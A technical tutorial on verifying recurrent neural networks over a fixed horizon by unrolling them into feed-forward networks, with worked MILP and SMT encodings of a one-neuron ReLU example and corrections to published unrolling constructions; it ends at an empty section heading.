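# Unrolling recurrent neural networks into feed-forward verification queries

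## Recurrent networks and questions about a fixed number of time steps

A neural network computes its output by passing a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every entry. In a feed-forward network, the vector passes through the layers once, and the network keeps nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes sequences, such as the words of an email or the frames of a voice recording. It applies the same function at every time step and passes a vector called the hidden state to the next step, so its output at each step can depend on all earlier inputs.

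Verifying a network means proving that it has some property for every input in a given set, usually an infinite one. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, says that the first attempt to do this by turning a network into logical constraints was in 2010. Most tools since then are designed for feed-forward networks. They can also be used on an RNN that runs for a fixed number of steps by unrolling it, which means making one copy of the recurrent function per step and connecting the copies in a row. The resulting network has no loops, so the tools can take it as input.

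### The cell and a one-neuron example

The plain RNN with ReLU activations follows two equations:

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

y_t = W_y h_t + b_y

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. ReLU is the function max(0, a), applied to each entry separately. Training sets the matrices W_h, W_x and W_y and the constant vectors b and b_y, which are the same at every step. The first equation is the cell, the function that computes the new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, counts the starting state h_0 as part of the network and describes the network as an automaton with infinitely many states, whose state is the hidden state and whose transition rule is the cell. Other cells, such as the LSTM with its gates, fit the same pattern with a more complicated function.

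Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use an example small enough to work out by hand. It has a single hidden neuron, every weight is 1, every constant is 0, and the state starts at 0:

h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t), with y_t = h_t

The network keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. The run below takes its first four inputs from Jacoby and colleagues and adds a fifth input of 3, for five steps in total.

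| Step t | Input x_t | Previous state h_(t−1) | Sum before ReLU | New state and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At step 4 the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the network keeps no information about the first four inputs. If the state before step 5 had been 2, the same input of 3 would have produced 5. A feed-forward network with one input and one output could not do this, because it always maps 3 to the same output.

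### Why the horizon has to be fixed

An RNN accepts sequences of any length, and Bollig shows that no general method can exist for proving properties over all of them. For RNNs with a ReLU cell and a single output between 0 and 1, reading sequences over a finite alphabet, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether some sequence scores at least one half. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which move between finitely many states with fixed probabilities as they read letters. An RNN of this kind can imitate any such automaton exactly, and the corresponding question about these automata was already known to be undecidable.

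Verification is much easier for feed-forward ReLU networks. When the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities, deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. Known methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case, but an algorithm can always find the answer eventually.

Fixing the number of steps, the horizon T, moves an RNN from the first situation to the second. As Albarghouthi explains, an RNN's loop runs once per input item, so the length of the input determines the number of iterations before execution begins, whereas in an ordinary program the number may depend on the data in complicated ways. However, an answer for T steps does not guarantee anything about step T + 1.

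### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. Q is the negation of the property to be proved. The query is satisfiable if some input satisfies P and the network's output for that input satisfies Q. Such an input is a counterexample to the property. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every input that satisfies P.

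Jacoby and colleagues use a feed-forward network that computes ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) as a warm-up. One property to check is that x ≤ 5 always gives an output below 20. The query combines x ≤ 5 with an output of at least 20. It is satisfiable because x = −10 gives exactly 20, so the property is false. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, follows the same convention. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each specification defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

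A query about an RNN must also specify the horizon T, the number of time steps it covers. In the running example, T is 5, each of the five inputs lies between −3 and 3, and a violation is an output of at least 16 at any step.

This query is unsatisfiable because h_t ≤ 3t for every t, which can be proved by induction. The bound holds for h_0 = 0. If h_(t−1) ≤ 3(t−1), then adding an input of at most 3 gives a sum of at most 3t. The ReLU either leaves that sum unchanged or replaces a negative sum with 0, which is also at most 3t. So each of the first five outputs is at most 15.

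Lowering the threshold from 16 to 15 changes the answer, because five inputs of 3 produce the outputs 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. No other sequence reaches 15, since a state of 15 at step 5 requires a state of 12 at step 4 and an input of 3, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Random testing would practically never find this input. Even with a threshold of 14, a violating run must use all five inputs, as four add up to 12 at most, and a sequence drawn uniformly from the allowed range reaches the threshold about once in 933,000 tries. If testing finds no violation at 16, that does not prove that none exists.

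A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property true, and complete if it also settles every query given enough time. Albarghouthi illustrates the difference with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function that linear constraints cannot express exactly. A verifier can instead enclose the curve in boxes, so that for inputs between 0 and 1 the constraints permit any output from 0.5 to 0.73. The constraints still allow every true behaviour of the network, so an unsatisfiable query is still a proof. But a solution may rely on an output that the real sigmoid never produces, in which case the result is inconclusive. ReLU consists of two straight pieces and needs no such enclosure, which is why complete verification concentrates on ReLU networks. Soundness and completeness usually refer to exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks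 proved robust over the real numbers were not robust at the level of bits.

### What the solvers do

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, one variable per neuron is 0 or 1 and indicates whether the ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. A MILP solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the remaining linear program, which takes polynomial time. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 has the value 0.4 in the solution, the solver splits the problem into one case for each permitted value and continues. MILP solvers can also maximise a quantity. In the running example, the solver could return 15 as the largest possible output, which answers the query for every threshold at once.

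A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula that joins linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" can be satisfied. It first treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol. For example, the logical part of the solver treats "x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10" as "p and q" and tries making both true. The arithmetic part then finds that the two inequalities contradict each other and rules the combination out. The search continues until the solver finds a consistent combination or exhausts them all. NeuralSAT, which came second in VNN-COMP 2025, has this design and uses bounds on the network's neurons to help the arithmetic part detect contradictions early. Albarghouthi regards linear SMT and MILP as equivalent problems but prefers SMT because the same formula can include strings or machine integers, which matters when ordinary code surrounds the network.

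Branch and bound begins with bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, though these may be wider than necessary. If the limits on the output exclude a violation, the query is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the query, either by dividing the input range in two or by treating one ReLU's active and inactive cases separately, and computes tighter limits for each part. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors and uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) applies branch and bound to RNNs. It splits the intervals of possible values so that each ReLU is exact on its own branch, but only at the time steps that contribute most to the result, because splitting everywhere in a long sequence would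 produce too many cases.

All of this assumes a network without loops. Bound propagation needs an order in which every neuron comes after the neurons that feed it, and a loop has no such order. Constraints don't work directly either, because each variable stands for one number, while the hidden state of an RNN takes a new value at every step. Writing the running example with a single state variable would give h = ReLU(h + x), which describes a state that does not change and holds only if the input is zero, or if the state is zero and the input negative. A faithful encoding needs a separate variable for the state at each step, which amounts to unrolling the network.

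*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) still describes most existing tools as built for feed-forward networks. But in the competition report, the teams behind α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT all list recurrent networks among the architectures their tools support.

### Last output, every output, or a closed loop

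Many applications use only the last output. A spam filter reads a whole email before it scores it, and a speaker-recognition network listens to a recording before it names the speaker. The usual property for such sequence classifiers is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the classification. Marzari and Marchesini express this property as a single number, a linear function of the final hidden state that is positive exactly when the property holds. Each input may vary within a small box around its nominal value, and the network is robust if the smallest reachable value of that number is above zero.

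Jacoby and colleagues pose queries of this kind about networks that distinguish 20 speakers. Each entry of the input may change by up to 0.01 at every step, and a violation means that, at the last step, the label that originally came second scores at least as high as the one that originally came first. Ruling out such violations proves slightly less than full robustness, because one of the other 18 speakers could overtake both. The competition format covers this case by counting any wrong class as a violation.

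In monitoring, a property must hold for every output. An RNN that watches a machine's sensors might have to keep its alarm score below a threshold for as long as the readings stay in their normal range, and a false alarm at step 3 is still a problem even if the score recovers by step 5. The property is violated if it fails at any step, so the violation becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or", as in the running example. One can also pose T separate queries, one for each step. The query about step t needs only the first t copies of the cell, since later inputs cannot affect an earlier output.

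In the running example, the distinction makes no difference because the largest output comes last. But if the fifth input is fixed at −3, the last output can reach only 9, while the fourth can still reach 12. With a threshold of 10, the query about the last output is then unsatisfiable, while the query about every step is satisfiable.

In control, the network's output changes its next input. Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case in ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for such closed loops (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The car ahead suddenly slows down, the network sets the acceleration of the car behind every 0.1 seconds, and the gap must stay above a safe distance for 5 seconds. The network therefore makes 50 decisions, and each one affects the speeds and distances it receives for the next. The controllers in this competition are feed-forward,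 so anything that carries over between decisions is stored outside the network. A recurrent controller would carry forward its hidden state as well as the state of the cars.

A closed-loop query must therefore include the environment as well as the network. Only the starting situation and any disturbances then remain free inputs. MILP and linear SMT solvers can handle such a query only if linear constraints can describe the environment too. They can't describe the cruise-control model exactly, because its air drag grows with the square of the speed.

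Leaving the environment out and letting every input range freely over its possible values is sound, because a property that holds for all input sequences also holds for those the environment can generate. However, the result can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that in the running example the environment responds to each output h_t by sending 3 − h_t as the next input. Whatever the first input is, the output never exceeds 3 and equals 3 from the second step on, but 15 is reachable in the query with free inputs.

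Marzari and Marchesini object that existing methods for recurrent policies, networks that choose actions from a history of partial observations, put boxes around the hidden state that admit histories the agent could never experience, which leads to spurious counterexamples. They conclude that exact worst-case verification is infeasible for these policies and instead estimate how often violations occur, with statistical error bounds. The hardness theorem behind that conclusion concerns measuring the volume of the bad hidden states, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. For a ReLU policy over a fixed horizon, in an environment that linear constraints can describe, deciding whether one exists stays in the same complexity class as feed-forward verification.

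## Proofs that the copied network computes the same function

Unrolling is only useful for verification if the loop-free network computes exactly what the RNN computes. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, proved that it does for ReLU networks, as part of the first method for verifying agents controlled by RNNs. The method turns the RNN into a layered feed-forward network, adds a model of the agent's environment, and passes both to a MILP solver. Their RNN has one recurrent layer, starts from a hidden state of zero and has no constant vectors. The constructions below add the constant vectors b and b_y, which do not affect the argument.

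### Two ways to lay out the network

In a layered network, all inputs enter at the first layer, and each later layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The RNN does not use x_3 until step 3, so layers 1 and 2 have to carry it forward. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this. In "input on start", the first layer multiplies every input by W_x, and the later layers carry the products. In "input on demand", the layers carry the raw inputs, and each layer multiplies only the input for its step by W_x.

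The table shows both versions for three steps. In the matrices, a semicolon starts a new row of blocks, I is the identity matrix (which copies a vector unchanged), and 0 is a block of zeros.

| Layer | Weights, input on start | Vector after the layer | Weights, input on demand | Vector after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (W_x 0 0 ; 0 W_x 0 ; 0 0 W_x) | h_1, W_x x_2, W_x x_3 | (W_x 0 0 ; 0 I 0 ; 0 0 I) | h_1, x_2, x_3 |
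| 2 | (W_h I 0 ; 0 0 I) | h_2, W_x x_3 | (W_h W_x 0 ; 0 0 I) | h_2, x_3 |
| 3 | (W_h I) | h_3 | (W_h W_x) | h_3 |
| 4 | W_y | y_3 | W_y | y_3 |

In a diagram of the input-on-start network, the input neurons for x_1, x_2 and x_3 form three groups side by side at the bottom. Connections weighted by W_x lead from x_1 up to the neurons for h_1, and from x_2 and x_3 up to two groups of holding neurons. The neurons for h_2 receive connections weighted by W_h from h_1 and connections of weight 1 from the first holding group. The values in the second holding group pass up one layer unchanged and then join at h_3. The input-on-demand diagram has the same staircase shape, but its holding neurons contain x_2 and x_3 themselves, and the W_x connections are where each input joins the state.

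For a horizon of T, every layer t from 2 to T has the same form as layer 2 in the table, with a lower-right identity block that carries the T − t inputs still to come. Only the neurons that compute the state receive the constant b. Akintunde and colleagues draw a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and four steps. Its hidden layers have 12, 9, 6 and 3 neurons in the first version and 9, 7, 5 and 3 in the second. The second version is narrower whenever an input has fewer entries than the hidden state.

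Anyone implementing the paper's constructions has to correct the printed matrices. They apply to row vectors, so they are transposed relative to the ones above, and from layer 2 onwards the identity block is one input too small. At the last step of input on start, the printed matrix is just W_h, so the final input would never reach the state. In input on demand, the identity block would have a negative size. The accompanying text correctly describes the intended operation, in which each hidden layer takes in one more input and combines it with the existing state.

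### The induction

The theorem is that the unrolled network's output equals the RNN's output y_T for every sequence of T inputs. For the input-on-demand unrolling, the proof shows by induction that the vector after layer t consists of h_t followed by the unused inputs x_(t+1), …, x_T.

Layer 1 multiplies x_1 by W_x, adds b and applies the ReLU. The result equals h_1 = ReLU(W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b) because h_0 is zero. The layer copies the other inputs.

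Suppose the claim holds after layer t − 1, so layer t receives h_(t−1), x_t, …, x_T. The top row of its weights computes W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t. Adding b and applying the ReLU gives h_t, by the definition of the cell. The bottom row drops h_(t−1) and x_t and copies the rest, so the claim also holds after layer t. After layer T only h_T remains, and the output layer computes W_y h_T + b_y, which is y_T.

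With input on start, each waiting input x_s is replaced by W_x x_s, so the top row adds this product instead of computing it. Akintunde and colleagues only sketch the proof, in which the output of layer k equals h_k. This equality holds for the layer's first block, and the induction also needs the claim about the carried values.

A query therefore has the same answer for both networks. If the feed-forward network has a counterexample, cutting that input vector into T pieces gives a sequence on which the RNN fails. Joining the T inputs of an RNN counterexample likewise gives a counterexample for the feed-forward network. For this reason, Jacoby and colleagues call the unrolled network "completely equivalent" to the RNN.

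The induction does not require a ReLU cell, so it also covers LSTMs, although their function is harder for a solver to express. A nonzero starting state only adds W_h h_0 to the first layer's constant. If the cell has several layers, so does each copy in the unrolled network, and the carried values must pass through all of them.

### Carrying negative values past a ReLU

The induction relies on carried values arriving unchanged. But Akintunde and colleagues define their feed-forward networks so that every neuron in a hidden layer applies a ReLU, and they make no exception for the holding neurons. Under a literal reading, every negative carried value becomes 0 and the theorem is false. With the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and −1, the one-neuron running example has a third output of 1. If a ReLU in layer 1 replaces the carried −1 with 0, the third output becomes 2.

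This kind of error can lead to a false proof. Suppose the first input is 3, the second is between −3 and 3, and the property is violated if the second output is at most 1. A second input of −3 gives a second output of 0, so the query is satisfiable. In the clipped network, the second input can never lower the total, so the second output is always at least 3 and a solver would report that the property holds.

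Carried values are often negative. In input on start, this happens whenever W_x x_t has a negative entry, even if all inputs are positive. In input on demand, it happens whenever an input is negative, as in the paper's main experiment, where an agent balances a pendulum and observes its angle and velocity, which are negative when the pendulum leans or moves to the left. Akintunde and colleagues write that inputs pass "unchanged" to the layer that needs them, so they presumably intended the holding neurons to be linear, but they don't explain how their tool, RNSVerify, encodes these neurons.

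Leaving out the activation function on the holding neurons is the simplest repair. In a MILP, such a neuron is just an equation and needs no 0-or-1 variable. If a tool's input format requires a ReLU on every neuron, the network can carry two numbers in place of one, because

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

for every x. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this identity to lengthen a shallow network so that it can run beside a deeper one. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) uses it to imitate connections that skip a layer, at a cost of two extra neurons per value. Neither part is ever negative, so the ReLUs in later layers leave them alone, and only the first pair gives the solver anything to decide.

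When the inputs have a known lower limit, a shift is more efficient. In the running example, where no input is below −3, the network can carry x + 3 and subtract the 3 when it combines the input with the state.

Another option is to drop the strict layering. In the drawing by Jacoby and colleagues, each copy of the cell has its own input neuron, connected directly to the state at that step, so no value has to be carried through intermediate layers. The unrolled network needs no repair if the verifier accepts such connections, or if a recursive encoding is used, since that writes each step's constraints directly.

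### Closing the loop

In the systems that Akintunde and colleagues verify, the RNN is an agent acting on an environment. The environment has a state s_n, of which the agent may see only a part, its observation o(s_n). The RNN reads all observations so far and outputs an action, and the environment's transition function E gives the next state:

s_(n+1) = E(s_n, RNN(o(s_0), …, o(s_n)))

The method handles two kinds of property. One is that a condition C holds after k steps, for example that a cart on a track of length 100 is at most 10 from the start after 5 steps. The other is that a condition C2 becomes true within k steps and a condition C1 holds until then. Each condition is one linear comparison or several joined by "or". The grammar leaves out "and" because the solver receives the negated condition, and negating comparisons joined by "or" gives inequalities that must all hold.

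The paper's Algorithm 1 checks the property "after k steps C holds". It starts with constraints that describe the initial states. In each round, it adds constraints that link the current state to the observation. It then adds an unrolled network that maps all observations so far to an action, and constraints that link the state and action to the next state. After k rounds, the solutions are exactly the possible runs of k steps. The algorithm then adds the negation of C for the final state and calls the solver, so any solution is a run that violates the property.

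Each round adds a complete unrolled network for the history up to that point, so later networks recompute hidden states that earlier ones already contain. Five steps therefore take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 copies of the cell, although the RNN itself applies the cell only five times.

The "until" procedure makes up to two solver calls at each step. It keeps only the runs that have not yet reached C2. If none remain, the property is true. If one of the remaining runs breaks C1 at this step, the property is false. Otherwise the procedure extends the remaining runs by one step. If any run has not reached C2 by step k, the property is false.

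The running example can serve as the agent in the earlier environment, which returns 3 − h for each output h. The environment's state is the agent's next input and starts between −3 and 3. The property requires the state to fall below 1 within 2 steps and to stay at or below 3 until then.

- At step 0, the runs that start between 1 and 3 have not reached the target. All of them satisfy the limit of 3.
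- At step 1, the state is 3 minus the starting value. Runs that started between 1 and 2 are still at 1 or above, and again none exceeds 3.
- At step 2, the hidden state of every remaining run is s_0 + (3 − s_0) = 3, so the environment's state is 0. No run remains, and the procedure returns true.

The example also shows that the printed algorithm's loop limits need care. For both properties, the counter runs from 0 "until" k. The loop for the "until" property has to include step k, because stopping after step 1 in this example would give the wrong answer. The loop for "after k steps" has to stop at k − 1, because another round would produce state k + 1. At step n the agent has made n + 1 observations, so the unrolled network needs length n + 1, but the printed version gives it length n.

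With these limits, every real run satisfies the constraints, because the unrolled network computes the same actions as the RNN. The method is therefore sound, since a correct solver cannot rule out a violating run when one exists. It is also complete for properties about the first k steps, because every solution is a real run and a MILP solver reaches an answer given enough time. In a talk on the paper, Akintunde and colleagues classify the verification problem as coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a violating run exists is NP-complete.

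This procedure's constraints tie every observation to the agent's earlier actions, so it admits only histories that the modelled environment can produce. Marzari and Marchesini's objection that verifiers admit histories the agent could never experience therefore does not apply to it.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended the result to several agents and to environments with more than one possible next state. They show that an algorithm can decide any property built from "and", "or", "not" and "at the next step". "C1 until C2, within k steps" expands into k + 1 alternatives, one for each step i from 0 to k, in which C2 holds at step i and C1 holds at every earlier step. All the alternatives must go into the same query, because different runs may reach C2 at different steps. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the general problem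 is undecidable without a step limit.

### Approximating the environment

Linear constraints cannot describe the pendulum exactly, just as they cannot describe the cruise-control model. With angle θ, velocity v and torque a, one time step is

v' = v + (15 sin θ + 3a)/20

θ' = θ + v'/20

The function that limits the torque to between −2 and 2 is piecewise linear, but the sine is not. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) trained small ReLU networks to approximate the nonlinear functions. The RNN method does the same, so its proofs apply to these approximations.

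The 2018 definition requires the approximation's error to be at most ε by some measure, which may be an average over sample points. An average can be tiny while the error at a particular state is large, and the solver searches all states, including the badly approximated ones. The paper points out that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that the trained one is good.

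Even a limit on the worst error grows over time. Suppose each step of the approximation is off by at most ε, and one step of the whole system, including the hidden state, enlarges an existing difference by a factor of at most L. After k steps the states can differ by up to

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With ε = 0.001 and k = 8, this is 0.008 if L is 1 and 0.255 if L is 2. The 2018 paper acknowledges that longer runs need finer approximations. It also mentions rounding in the solver as a source of error, but reports that it caused no problems.

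Errors of this size could matter in the pendulum experiment. One query tested whether the angle stays above −π/70, about −0.0449, after three steps. RNSVerify found a counterexample that starts upright and at rest, in which the agent applies a torque of −1 three times and the angle ends at −0.046. That is only about a thousandth of a radian below the bound, so a slightly worse approximation could have produced the violation by mistake. The violation appears to be genuine, because putting the same three torques into the equations above gives a final angle of −0.0464. A complete check would also run the RNN on the true states to confirm that it chooses the same torques.

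A counterexample can always be checked in this way, but a proof cannot, because it covers infinitely many runs. Extending a proof to the real environment requires a guaranteed limit δ on the error of a single step, for every state and action in the relevant range. The constraints can then allow the next state to be anywhere within δ of the approximation. As with the boxes around the sigmoid, an unsatisfiable query then proves the property for the real environment, but some counterexamples may be spurious. The model of Hosseini and colleagues permits several possible next states and could express this. They describe the assumption of linear pieces as "insignificant" because it covers ReLU networks and because other systems can be approximated to any precision. That is reasonable for the agent, but a proof about the real environment still depends on the known limit on the error.

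### Other sequence lengths

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the bounded search among the method's limitations, along with the linear environment model and poor scaling. In the running example, the outputs stay below 16 for five steps, but a sixth input of 3 can bring the total to 18.

The unrolled network of Akintunde and colleagues has one output, computed from the last hidden state, so the equivalence theorem for length 5 covers only the fifth output. One can cover the first four by posing separate queries for the shorter sequences or, as Jacoby and colleagues do, by reading an output from every copy of the cell. In a strictly layered network, the second approach requires passing the early outputs through the remaining layers without the ReLU changing them, as with the inputs held for later time steps.

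The longest query covers all the shorter ones in one case. If the RNN has no constant vector b and starts at zero, inputs of zero leave its state at zero, so a sequence of three inputs has the same final output as the same sequence with two zeros in front. If every step also has the same input range and that range includes zero, any last output possible after three steps is also possible after five. A constant of 1 in the running example would break this, because each leading zero would raise the state by 1.

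Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, present the ability to handle a varying number of steps as an advantage of their recursive method over unrolling. In the layered construction, the width of the first layer depends on T, so a longer horizon requires a new network. The recursive method only has to add the constraints for one more step to those it already has. Each answer from its bounded procedure still applies to a fixed number of steps. For properties that must hold at every future step, they use a separate algorithm that looks for a set of states the system can never leave. This algorithm is sound but not complete.

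## Writing the copies as solver constraints and counting them

In a MILP, each ReLU has a 0-or-1 variable that selects one of its two straight pieces. The big-M encoding ties this variable to the neuron's values with linear inequalities. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a version with separate bounds for each neuron. Let a be the sum that enters the ReLU and y its output, and suppose that a always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The four inequalities are

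y ≥ a

y ≥ 0

y ≤ a − l(1 − z)

y ≤ u·z

where z is 0 or 1. If z is 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ a. Together with the first it forces y = a, and the second then requires a to be at least 0. If z is 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0, and the first requires a to be at most 0. In both cases the inequality left over only restates a bound that holds anyway. The solutions are therefore exactly the pairs in which y = max(0, a).

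The name comes from an older version that uses one large constant M, replacing l with −M and u with M. RNSVerify takes this version from the 2018 paper on memoryless agents by Akintunde and colleagues, which requires only that M exceed the size of every possible sum. In a footnote, Hosseini and colleagues give a shorter formula, y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y = δx, where δ is 0 or 1. It describes the ReLU correctly but multiplies two variables, so a MILP needs the four inequalities instead.

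### The five steps of the running example

In the running example, the sum at step t is h_(t−1) + x_t. The previous state lies between 0 and 3(t − 1) and the input between −3 and 3, so the sum lies between −3 and 3t. Putting these bounds into the four inequalities gives the constraints for all five steps.

| Step | Bounds on the sum | Lower limits on the state | Upper limit that uses l | Upper limit that uses u |
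|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to 3 | h_1 ≥ x_1, h_1 ≥ 0 | h_1 ≤ x_1 + 3(1 − z_1) | h_1 ≤ 3z_1 |
| 2 | −3 to 6 | h_2 ≥ h_1 + x_2, h_2 ≥ 0 | h_2 ≤ h_1 + x_2 + 3(1 − z_2) | h_2 ≤ 6z_2 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | h_3 ≥ h_2 + x_3, h_3 ≥ 0 | h_3 ≤ h_2 + x_3 + 3(1 − z_3) | h_3 ≤ 9z_3 |
| 4 | −3 to 12 | h_4 ≥ h_3 + x_4, h_4 ≥ 0 | h_4 ≤ h_3 + x_4 + 3(1 − z_4) | h_4 ≤ 12z_4 |
| 5 | −3 to 15 | h_5 ≥ h_4 + x_5, h_5 ≥ 0 | h_5 ≤ h_4 + x_5 + 3(1 − z_5) | h_5 ≤ 15z_5 |

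Including the limits on the five inputs, this makes 15 variables and 30 inequalities. The earlier run with inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 and 3 satisfies them with z equal to 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1. At step 4 the sum is −2, so z_4 must be 0, because setting it to 1 would require h_4 to be both at most −2 and at least 0.

The weights are the same in every row, but the last constant grows from 3 to 15. How fast it grows depends on the recurrent weight, which is 1 here. With a recurrent weight of 2, the upper bound at step t would be 3(2^t − 1), which is 93 at step 5 and more than three million at step 20. With a weight of 1/2, the bound would stay below 6.

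Very large constants cause numerical trouble. MILP solvers treat a variable as an integer when its value is within a small tolerance of an integer, typically 0.00001. In the doubling network, a z_20 of 0.00001 would count as 0, yet it would allow a sum of 0 to produce an output of almost 3. The solver could then report a counterexample that the network does not have.

The constants also affect how much the solver can prove before it starts splitting cases. Its first linear program lets z take any value between 0 and 1. At step t of the running example, this allows a sum of 0 to produce an output of up to 3t/(t + 1), which is 1.5 at step 1 and 2.5 at step 5, although the true output is 0. The linear program still settles the query about an output of at least 16, because the bound in the last row limits h_5 to 15.

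If the same query uses a single M for all steps, M has to be larger than 15. With M = 16, the linear program accepts the inputs 3, 3 and 1.75 with outputs of 9.5, 14.25 and 16, although the network's real outputs are 3, 6 and 7.75. The solver has to split cases to rule this out, unless it tightens the constants itself.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much narrow bounds matter on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their verifier normally computes bounds for the small set of images around a given input. When it computed bounds for all valid images instead, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Part of that difference arises because narrow bounds show that some neurons are always active or always inactive, and those neurons need no z.

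Better constants cannot close the whole gap, because the big-M inequalities use only the sum and ignore the separate ranges of its parts. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives an "ideal" formulation of a single ReLU, meaning that every corner of the relaxed region has a whole-number z. It needs exponentially many inequalities. In the running example, where each ReLU has two inputs, one of the additional inequalities is

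h_t ≤ h_(t−1) + 3z_t

This constraint holds when the neuron is active, because an input adds at most 3, and when it is inactive, because h_t is then 0. When the old state and the input are both 0, the constraint lowers the relaxed limit on the output to 1.5 at every step. It contains no constant that grows with t.

In the pendulum agent of Akintunde and colleagues, each hidden neuron takes 16 old state values and at least two inputs, so the full set would have more than 260,000 inequalities per neuron. The solver therefore adds only those that the current relaxed solution violates. On small digit-classification problems, this was seven times as fast as using the standard cuts of the commercial solver Gurobi. The formulation is ideal for a single neuron, but a chain of neurons can still leave a gap between the relaxed and exact solutions.

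### Keeping each ReLU whole

An SMT solver can work without z. It can take each ReLU as a choice between two cases, where a_t stands for the sum h_(t−1) + x_t:

(a_t ≥ 0 and h_t = a_t) or (a_t ≤ 0 and h_t = 0)

In a general-purpose solver, the logical part chooses the ReLU cases. Marabou, the neural network solver that Jacoby and colleagues use, instead stores the linear equations and bounds separately from a list of the pairs (a_t, h_t) that must satisfy the ReLU constraint. It first finds values that satisfy the linear part. If a pair violates its ReLU constraint, Marabou changes one of the two values and solves the linear part again. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs of the same pair have failed. It also deduces tighter bounds as it works, which can determine which case a ReLU is in without a split.

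In the running example, suppose the last output is at least 16. Then the last ReLU is active, so h_4 + x_5 is at least 16, and h_4 must be at least 13 because x_5 is at most 3. The fourth ReLU is therefore active too. Repeating this step three more times gives h_3 ≥ 10, h_2 ≥ 7 and h_1 ≥ 4. The first input would then have to be at least 4, but it is at most 3. These deductions let the solver rule out all 32 combinations of active and inactive cases for the five ReLUs without splitting.

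With a threshold of 15, the same deductions end at h_1 ≥ 3. The first input can reach 3, so the solver finds the counterexample, in which all five inputs are 3. Deductions rarely settle this much in real networks. When weights have both signs, a high output often leaves the states of many earlier neurons undetermined, and the solver has to split on some of them.

### A violation at some step

So far the violation has concerned only the last output. Jacoby and colleagues pose the query for all five steps, so the violation is

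h_1 ≥ 16 or h_2 ≥ 16 or h_3 ≥ 16 or h_4 ≥ 16 or h_5 ≥ 16

An SMT solver accepts this formula as it stands. In a MILP all constraints must hold together, so the "or" needs five more 0-or-1 variables, v_1 to v_5, which indicate where the violation happens:

h_t ≥ 16v_t for each step t

v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5 ≥ 1

The second constraint makes at least one v_t equal to 1, and the output at that step must then be at least 16. Where v_t is 0, the first constraint requires only h_t ≥ 0, which is always true. If outputs could be negative, the first constraint would need its own large constant to disable it when v_t is 0.

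Bounds can shorten the list. With a threshold of 10, the first three outputs cannot violate the property, because they are at most 3, 6 and 9. Only h_4 ≥ 10 and h_5 ≥ 10 remain. When Tjeng and colleagues search for a misclassified image, they likewise drop every class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another. Shortening the list matters more for classifiers that have to be right at every step. A network that distinguishes 20 speakers has 19 possible wrong answers at each step, so a recording of 20 steps gives 380 alternatives.

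Some properties over time need no extra variables. For example, if an alarm must sound at least once in five steps, the property fails only when the alarm is silent at all five, which a MILP can encode as five ordinary inequalities.

When a property allows the limit itself, its violation is a strict inequality, which MILP solvers do not accept. For example, if the output may be at most 15, a violation is an output strictly above 15. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use the solver to find the largest possible output, then compare it with the limit.

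### Sharing the hidden state between steps

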